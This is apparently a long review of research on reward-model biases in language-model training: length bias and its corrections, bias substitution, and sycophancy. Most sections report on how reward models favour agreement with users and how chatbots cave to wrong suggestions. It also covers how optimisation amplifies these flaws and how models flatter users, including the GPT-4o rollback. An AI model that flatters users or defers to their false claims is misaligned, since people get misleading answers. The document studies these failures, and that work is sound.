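A reader might also reasonably prefer the short solution to a simple sum. Fein and colleagues allow for this, requiring only that verbosity alone should not make an incorrect answer outscore a correct one. If the rewrites are correct, the newer models fail that standard, whether they penalise the length, the repetition or the irrelevant context. Verbose rewrites of the incorrect solutions would help to show whether the rewriting introduced mistakes. If the models scored the correct solution higher as reliably when both solutions were verbose as when both were concise, it probably didn't.

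Ordinary differences in length affect the newer models' rewards much less. In another test, the researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answer each maths question 64 times and correlated reward with length across those answers. The average correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models, including 0.03 for AllenAI's. On AlpacaEval's more open-ended prompts, it was between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models and −0.06 for AllenAI's. These correlations don't control for quality, so better content in the longer answers could hide a penalty for length. Still, they suggest the sign change applies to heavily padded answers and not to length in general.

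### Removing a direction

The correction in the table changes the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers (h) from which the last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues averaged this state over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction p. They then removed the part of every answer's state that lies along p:

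corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the state were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected state would be (0, 4). The reward model needs no retraining.

The correction closed most of the gap for four of the five models, but this doesn't show that length caused the gap. Subtracting the difference between the averages makes the average states of the two groups identical on the data used to find p. If the last layer is linear, as it usually is, their average scores become identical too, whatever caused the gap. If the rewrites had been full of mistakes, the correction would also have cancelled the penalty for those mistakes.

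As a better test of the correction, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to maths questions that they had not used to find the direction. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their penalty for verbose rewrites apparently seldom determines which ordinary answer they rank first.

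For AlpacaEval, the researchers found a new direction by comparing the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. According to AlpacaEval's length-controlled judge, the corrected choices beat the uncorrected ones slightly more than half the time with four of the reward models, but only 46.2% of the time with AllenAI's, which had the largest penalty for verbosity.

On RewardBench2, the length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't count this as a meaningful loss because they set the limit at five points. That limit is generous, because the benchmark's top five models span about five points.

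### The order of options and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues also report a position bias, which concerns the order of the options listed in the question rather than the order of two competing answers. When a question listed four possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa was 13 to 37 points more accurate if the right one came last, depending on the dataset. The newer models were 0 to 24 points more accurate when it came first.

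To measure style, the researchers calculated how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to nine others. They then correlated this measure with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, gave higher scores to text that was unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37). These were the strongest associations, and they didn't follow model families. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text that was predictable to its own base model (−0.05). The researchers describe the rewards as contaminated by style, but they didn't control for quality, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may just be good at predicting good answers.

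### Corrections that overshoot

Some corrections estimate the effect of length across a whole dataset, although training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose hard prompts get 400-word answers that a reward model scores 5, and easy prompts get 200-word answers that it scores 3. Within each prompt, the model ignores length. Across the dataset, every extra 100 words appears to add a point. Subtracting a point per 100 words removes the overall correlation, but an answer then loses a point for being 100 words longer than another answer to the same prompt, even though the model hadn't rewarded the extra length.

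Fein and colleagues retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a 2025 method by Huang, Qiu and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models ended up with a negative correlation, as low as −0.23. On the maths questions they ended up with a positive one, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

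The same distinction may explain why the newer models' scores rise with length across RewardBench2 as a whole (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), even though these models penalise verbose maths solutions. Prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores.

Balancing the training data can also overcorrect the length bias. *A Long Way to Go* proposed several remedies, including balanced preference data, explicit length penalties, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 pairs, a developer can balance the data by deleting 400 of those. But for prompts that need a long answer, such as a request for a week's itinerary, the deleted pairs are the ones that train the reward model to score complete answers higher.

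Fein and colleagues cite *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) for the observation that existing length corrections often go too far and make the trained chatbot worse. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the results in that paper and in *A Long Way to Go* as signs that length balancing may have overcorrected. They add that neither study measured other features, so another bias may have replaced the length bias.

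Wang and colleagues build the correction into the training of the reward model. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the scores in different groups have different distributions:

training loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between length groups)

They argue that a score that ignores length should have the same distribution in every group, although matching distributions don't prove that it ignores length. This requirement is too strict if the long answers really are better. A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, so long answers can still score higher on average if people chose them more often.

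When the researchers trained a Llama 3 chatbot with these reward models, both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also had reward models with different values of λ rank 50 answers to each prompt. Shorter answers moved up the ranking as λ increased, which they interpret as a reduction in length bias. This interpretation is correct only until length and rank are unrelated. Beyond that point, a larger λ creates a bias towards brevity unless the shorter answers are better.

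### How a length correction can change confidence

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of length bias can change other features of the chatbot's answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that when one cue is removed from the reward, training pushes the chatbot toward correlated cues instead.

A small example with two features, length and confident wording, shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the original chatbot's answers the two have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. If both features follow a bell curve and β is 1, training changes their averages by:

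change in length = weight on length + correlation × weight on confidence

change in confidence = weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 (bias removed) | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 (length penalised) | 0.5 | −1.25 | +1.0 |

The changes are in standard deviations. In the first row, the reward for confidence raises confidence by 0.5, but the reward for length adds hedging, which lowers it by the same amount. Without the reward for length, nothing offsets the reward for confidence, so the chatbot becomes more confident even though that reward hasn't changed. If length also had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, removing its reward would lower accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations.

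A test on a fixed set of answers would miss this side effect. It would correctly show that the weight on length had fallen to zero and the weight on confidence had not changed, but the side effect depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the chatbot's own answers. If the chatbot's longer answers hedged no more than its short ones, the same correction would not change how confident its answers are.

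Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four chatbots for which the same corrected reward model produces four different outcomes: a clean success, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution of one bias for another, and an overcorrection. Any score computed on the fixed test set is identical in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. To tell the cases apart, developers have to use the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select its answers, then measure quality and the other features in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

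Their definition of substitution is broad, though. It includes any change in another undesirable feature between the chatbot trained with the original reward and the one trained with the corrected reward. In the example above, suppose the reward model gave confidence no weight. Rewarding length would then lower confidence by 0.5, and removing that reward would return it to its original level. This would count as substitution, although the correction only undid a side effect of rewarding length.

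### A length penalty in training

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the maths test. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

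They ran the training with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each. At λ = 8, the chatbot lost 8 points for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

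AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test did not change. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and both confidence measures stayed at the original chatbot's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

The rise in confidence fits the proposed mechanism, because a length penalty discourages hedging and Skywork-Llama-8B does nothing to encourage it. Like the other reward models in *One Bias After Another*, it favours confident wording. Its accuracy fell by 27 points on average when Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers.

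The loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to substitution. Sounding more confident doesn't by itself make a trivia answer wrong. The chatbot may have become less accurate because it wrote less before answering. If so, the penalty removed useful text, and the extra confidence was a separate effect. The result counts as harmful substitution under the researchers' definition either way, because confidence changed and accuracy fell.

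It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose solutions in the maths test, but it scored longer answers slightly higher on AlpacaEval. The researchers chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating the reward model's bias and subtracting it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a length penalty, but not the effect of a correction based on an accurate measurement of the bias.

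Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore also favour endorsement, but the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in the training experiment.

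Asking the penalised chatbot to answer the trivia questions at its former length would help explain why it became less accurate. If its accuracy recovered while its confidence stayed high, the shorter answers probably caused the loss. A further training run could keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confident wording, with the method Fein and colleagues used for length. If confidence still rose, that preference could not fully explain the rise.

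## Do reward models pay for agreement with the user?

A bias toward agreement is harder to test for than a bias toward length, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the claim that reward models favor agreement even when the user is wrong, and that they learn this from people. Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on preference data, which can only show a correlation, and then experimented on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2.

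### What people's choices reward

The regression used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and gave each feature a score φ of +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature to predict which answer people had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The prediction was right for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's "beliefs, biases, and preferences" was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. People also preferred truthful responses.

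That feature covers a lot of harmless behaviour. For example, a user who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference that a good answer matches. The published effect also adds together two features, one for views the user states and one for views the user implies, which gives it an advantage when ranked against single features. The regression controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could label it.

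In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and sorted the claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. Each gap below is the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

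| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers call people's preference for agreement weak and say it is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. It looks weak partly because so many pairs are ties. Without the ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the earlier example, training turned a similar preference, 60% for longer answers, into 98%.

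Chatbot Arena doesn't fit the second half of their description either, since its largest gap in the main breakdown is for invalid moral claims. That number may be imprecise, because although the researchers left out groups of 100 pairs or fewer, a slightly larger group would still have a margin of error of about 14 points. The two answers in a pair also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. The main breakdown has no figure for false factual claims, where sycophancy would be easiest to establish.

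### Tests of the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The Claude 2 reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

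This is an intervention, because the researchers controlled which answers the reward model saw, but the answers differed in more than agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% could reflect a preference for fuller answers. For the 45%, the researchers had used a related reward model to pick the best of 4,096 agreeing answers, and they describe no such selection for the corrections. They were deliberately testing whether a polished falsehood could beat a correction, not whether agreement itself raises the reward.

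A matched control would score the same two answers with the user's opinion deleted from the prompt. If the reward model still prefers the false answer, it has failed to detect the falsehood, and the user's opinion did not cause the preference. Similarly, the crowd-workers who compared these answers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the false answer probably did so because they believed it, not because it flattered them.

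Another experiment used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The researchers compared the ordinary Claude 2 reward model with a version prompted with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The ordinary version picked more sycophantic answers from the same candidates, so it penalised sycophancy less than it could have.

But compared with taking an answer at random, selecting one with the ordinary reward model still reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy tested: adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, however, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often, and it also more often gave kinder feedback on texts the user liked. The prompts and the optimisation method differed, and Sharma and colleagues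 reasonably call the results mixed.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause. Perez and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). When users described their views and then asked multiple-choice questions, large Anthropic models tended to give the answer that matched those views, both before and after preference training.

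In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran these tests on OpenAI's base models, which had no preference training, and reported on LessWrong that they were not sycophantic at any size. The two sets of models came from different companies and had learned from different text. A base model only continues the text it is given, so it may agree with the user if its training text contained many conversations with obliging assistants, and otherwise it may not. This explanation is a guess, since neither company had published its training data.

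The two results can both be right, because they concern different models. To show that a reward model favoured sycophancy, researchers need to compare the chatbot before and after training or test the reward directly, because a sycophantic chatbot isn't enough evidence by itself.

### Sixty-four answers on each side

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the reward directly. They used factual questions to which the user adds an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The measure is the mean reward gap:

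gap = average reward of the agreeing answers − average reward of the correcting answers

The gap was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts for each of the three reward models. All three scored the correction higher on most prompts, so the result doesn't show a general preference for agreement. The researchers rightly describe the share as substantial, but a reward model that scored answers without regard to agreement or accuracy would have a positive gap on about half of the prompts.

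Some of the positive gaps may have other causes. The instructions for the agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user could be wrong, which would make those answers sound more confident, and many reward models score confident wording higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. In 1,817 of their 8,339 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. Agreeing answers should score higher on these prompts, which would inflate the share if the researchers counted them. One of the printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour, so the user has made no error to correct.

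### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training against a given reward makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In the formula from the section on length, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. Let M be the average of e^(reward/β) over a group of answers, weighted by how often the original chatbot gives them. Then:

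new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × M(agreeing answers) / M(correcting answers)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when M is larger for the agreeing answers. If the penalty is strong, so that the chatbot changes little, this depends on whether the mean reward gap is positive. If the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages.

Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers then have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β = 10, a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 50.9% of the time. With β = 1, most of its answers are excellent corrections and it agrees only 14.7% of the time, whereas the averages alone would have predicted more agreement.

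The chatbot's original odds of agreeing also matter. If it agrees with a false claim 1% of the time, doubling those odds raises the rate to only about 2%. The researchers generated equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, which let them measure the gap precisely, but the share of prompts with a positive gap doesn't show how much more sycophantic a real chatbot would become.

They also trace the gap to the people who compare the answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes these people's choices, the gap equals their average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favor correction even when people choose agreement more often. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9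 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward model learns a slight preference for correction. Counting choices, as in the table of preference datasets, therefore can't show which way a reward model will lean.

To test the predictions, the researchers sorted prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to ordinary answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This partly answers the objection about style, because a gap that came only from the special instructions wouldn't have predicted which ordinary answers were selected. The researchers also found that a public chatbot became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but it was trained separately, so this doesn't test the gaps they measured.

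### Caving to the user and being helped

Fein and colleagues kept the candidate answers fixed and changed the user's message, which is closer to the control missing from the Claude 2 experiment. They had their five reward models choose among the answers to a multiple-choice question, then choose again after adding "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message. A reward model caves if it switches from the right answer to the wrong one the user suggests, and is helped if it switches from a wrong answer to the right one the user suggests.

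| Reward model | Caves, all datasets | Keeps its right answer when the user backs it | Caves, range over four datasets | Is helped, range over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 55.3–86.9% | 27.8–61.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 33.6–59.6% | 18.6–69.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 19.5–36.5% | 35.3–57.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 26.5–75.6% | 70.1–96.3% |
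| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 11.7–51.0% | 27.3–50.2% |

All five reward models sometimes favour agreement with the user, but the rates vary too much to summarise in one number. Skywork-Llama-8B did so on 11.7% of one set of general-knowledge questions and 51.0% of the maths questions.

The middle column works as an accidental control. There, the user suggests the right answer that the reward model had already chosen, so neither accuracy nor agreement favors a switch. DeBERTa still switched away from the right answer about 40% of the time, so merely adding a sentence to the prompt must disrupt its choices. That disruption probably also explains some of its switches when the user suggests a different answer. AllenAI's model almost never dropped a right answer that the user supported, so its 58.3% is much better evidence of deference to the user.

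Whether this deference makes the rewards worse depends on how often users are right. On MMLU, AllenAI's model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 50.0% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the user's right one 82.6% of the time. Suppose it would get 700 of 1,000 questions right on its own. If users suggest the right answer half the time, regardless of how hard the question is, it gains 124 right answers and loses 175. If users are right 70% of the time, it gains 173 and loses 105.

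Fein and colleagues applied the method they had used for length bias, this time removing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On one collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B then caved less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but users also helped it less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On maths, AllenAI's model caved more than before. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is too entangled with useful signals for a simple correction. A simpler reading is that the direction captures agreement in general, whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it was likely to reduce the help too.

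### Written principles against sycophancy

Developers can also have a language model judge answers by written principles instead of human choices. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public document on how its chatbot should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Three open models each scored answers on the criteria and separately ranked the answers according to the constitution. For each model, the researchers then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of the scores, to reproduce the model's ranking.

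For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised the reward even though the principles opposed it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Human raters can't have caused Gemma's positive weight directly, because a model ranked the answers, but human preferences may still have shaped Gemma's own training.

The sycophancy criterion is unusually careful, since the grader compares each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. But its weight is still a regression coefficient, estimated alongside 88 others. If Gemma's rankings favoured some kind of warmth that the other criteria didn't measure, the regression could have attributed that effect to sycophancy.

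Gaebler and colleagues then made the weight more negative and trained chatbots on the answers that scored highest. The chatbots' ratings of a text came to depend much less on whether the user said they liked it, even for arguments, which the training had left out. This worked for all three models, including GPT-OSS, whose original reward already penalised sycophancy. So the experiment shows that a penalty reduces sycophancy, but not that a positive weight had caused it.

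Written criteria can also favour agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, chosen because judges applying them tended to prefer sycophantic answers. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for neutral ones. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. But it was small for such blunt instructions, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

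### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

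This is good evidence that changes in training can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, and that the developer's usual tests can miss it. It is weaker evidence about the new reward signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a comparison that separated them. Memory can affect sycophancy without any change in reward. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a prompt, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o mini.

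If OpenAI's account is right, its main reward signal discouraged sycophancy, so the case doesn't support the claim that reward models in general reward agreement. The source of the ratings may explain the difference. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the message, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake. The preference data weakly support this conjecture. The gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users, who vote on answers to their own questions, and 3.4 points among HH-RLHF's crowd-workers, who were playing users. The answers in the two datasets also differed, so a proper test would have the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater judge the same pair of answers.

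## Is deference to the user different from trust in any source?

Fein and colleagues' reward models often switched to an option after the user wrote "I think the answer is" and named it. That looks like deference to the user, but they might have switched just as readily if the prompt had credited the option to a textbook or a stranger. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this possibility on four models that answer questions: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. (Shapira also led the study of reward gaps for agreement.)

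The researchers argue that sycophancy about facts is a failure of in-context updating, the ordinary process by which a model revises its answer when the prompt contains new information. On this view, the model gives too much weight to unsupported opinions from several sources, including the user.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model, the researchers kept the questions it answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, the one Llama-3.3-70B selected as most plausible. They attributed the endorsement to the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a neutral third party (such as a friend), an expert, a reference work, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called.

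Every kind of source sometimes led the models to the wrong answer. Credible outside sources did so far more often than the user, and the user more often than a neutral third party. With most models, a user who reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself.

The researchers also told the models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as this figure rose. Some of these switches may be good reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options. If a source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options, it is 81 times as likely to name C when C is right as when the model's own answer is right:

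0.9 / (0.1 / 9) = 81

A model that began 19 to 1 in favour of its own answer over C should now favour C by about 4 to 1. But if half of the source's mistakes fall on the most tempting wrong option, the source is only 18 times as likely to say C when C is right as when the model's answer is right, and the model should narrowly keep its own answer. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model updated badly. The researchers judge an update by the evidence the model had at the time. That is difficult when a user says "I believe the answer is C", because the prompt doesn't indicate how often this user is right.

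### Conflict with the user, and answers the user can't see

In another test, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer, for example "A university professor says the answer is B. I believe the answer is D." The researchers also swapped the answers so that neither side always had the more plausible one. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. Pitting the user against a stranger would be a stricter test of whether the user has special influence.

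Models might also agree with users to please them, without changing their own judgment of the answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the reply. One of the checks was a side task in which the choice that earned the most points depended on who would see the reply.

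This is evidence against the explanation that the model judges the user wrong and agrees only when the user can see its reply. But both prompts told the model that only factual correctness counted towards its score, which removed one reason to please the user even when the user could see the reply. The test also doesn't show how the behaviour arose. If training rewarded agreement, the model could have learned a habit of moving towards users' opinions, which would persist when the user can't see the reply. Training might also favour agreement unintentionally. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which sycophancy arises because answers that confirm the user's belief get less scrutiny.

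### Less sycophantic, or harder to persuade

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then compared how often each model adopted the same claims from the user and from credible sources.

| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most claims from credible sources. It distinguished less between credible sources and the user. Its odds of following a credible source were about 1.4 times its odds of following the user, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet 5.

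These rates don't show which model gave better answers. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right, so adopting it was an improvement. If a model adopts the claim or keeps its first answer, its final accuracy is:

accuracy = 50% + (rate of adopting right claims − rate of adopting wrong claims) / 2

A model with an average adoption rate of 78% could be adopting every right claim and 56% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 72%. Or it could be adopting 78% of both, for an accuracy of 50%.

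Opus 5 might just be more confident in its first answers. To control for such differences between models, the researchers gave individual models prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and they also changed the internal activations of two small open models. The models then adopted both the user's claims and credible sources' claims less often, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The two drops were correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. One prompt reduced the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 57.0% to 35.9%.

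### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. To look for a shared one, Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that supported sycophantic answers. They estimated how much less likely those answers would become if they set a weight w to zero:

estimated effect = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The loss is the negative log probability of the sycophantic answer, so a large positive effect identifies a weight that supports that answer. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, out of billions, to zero. On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Performance on most general tests stayed close to the original.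 Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size hardly changed how often the models gave in.

The models also became less responsive to claims from outside sources, even though the search had used none. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the option it supported.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
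| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Right, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The experiment shows that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. The intervention worked poorly for Llama, because it removed about half of the response to right claims and only 35 to 40% of the response to wrong ones. Qwen lost more of its response to wrong claims than to right ones.

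The weights behind deference to users and trust in reliable sources only partly overlap. When the researchers repeated the search using reliable sources instead of users, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original search with new examples recovered 85% and 70% of the original weights, so each behaviour probably also has weights of its own.

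The shared part may also be cruder than weighing evidence. It may be a tendency to pick whichever option the prompt endorses, which would make a model follow users and experts alike. If so, removing the weights should have less effect on how the model responds to claims that only cast doubt on its answer, without suggesting another. The Llama results fit this explanation, since removing the weights reduced the response to doubts about a right answer by only 11 to 13%. The Qwen results don't fit it, because the reduction was about 40%, as large as for suggestions.

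### How much the user adds

The term sycophancy best fits the extra influence an opinion has when it comes from the user rather than from a neutral third party. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured this extra influence on questions with uncertain answers, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. It asked models for a probability in three versions of each prompt: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of a person identified only by a common first name, and one with the same opinion in the user's voice. The shifts below are in log-odds, towards the stated opinion.

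| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

Most of the apparent sycophancy that a simple before-and-after test would find in GPT-4o-mini also occurs when a third party takes the user's place. In the small Llama models, nearly all of it is specific to the user. From a starting point of 50%, the user's extra influence would raise the probability to 52% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for Llama 3.2 1B. The 76% figure is unstable, since the shift behind it fell from 1.163 to 0.350 when the researchers took five estimates per question instead of one.

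This extra shift may not be an attempt to please the user. The person asking may know more about the situation than a stranger identified only by first name. In the MMLU-Pro test, the neutral version sometimes read "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C", which could suggest that the user was not convinced. A third party as well informed as the user would be a better control.

### Flattery without a false claim

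People also call a chatbot sycophantic when it praises them too much, even if no fact is in dispute. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a narrower definition: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and the model's independent reasoning or willingness to correct the user weakens. Sympathy that leaves the advice unchanged would not count as sycophancy.

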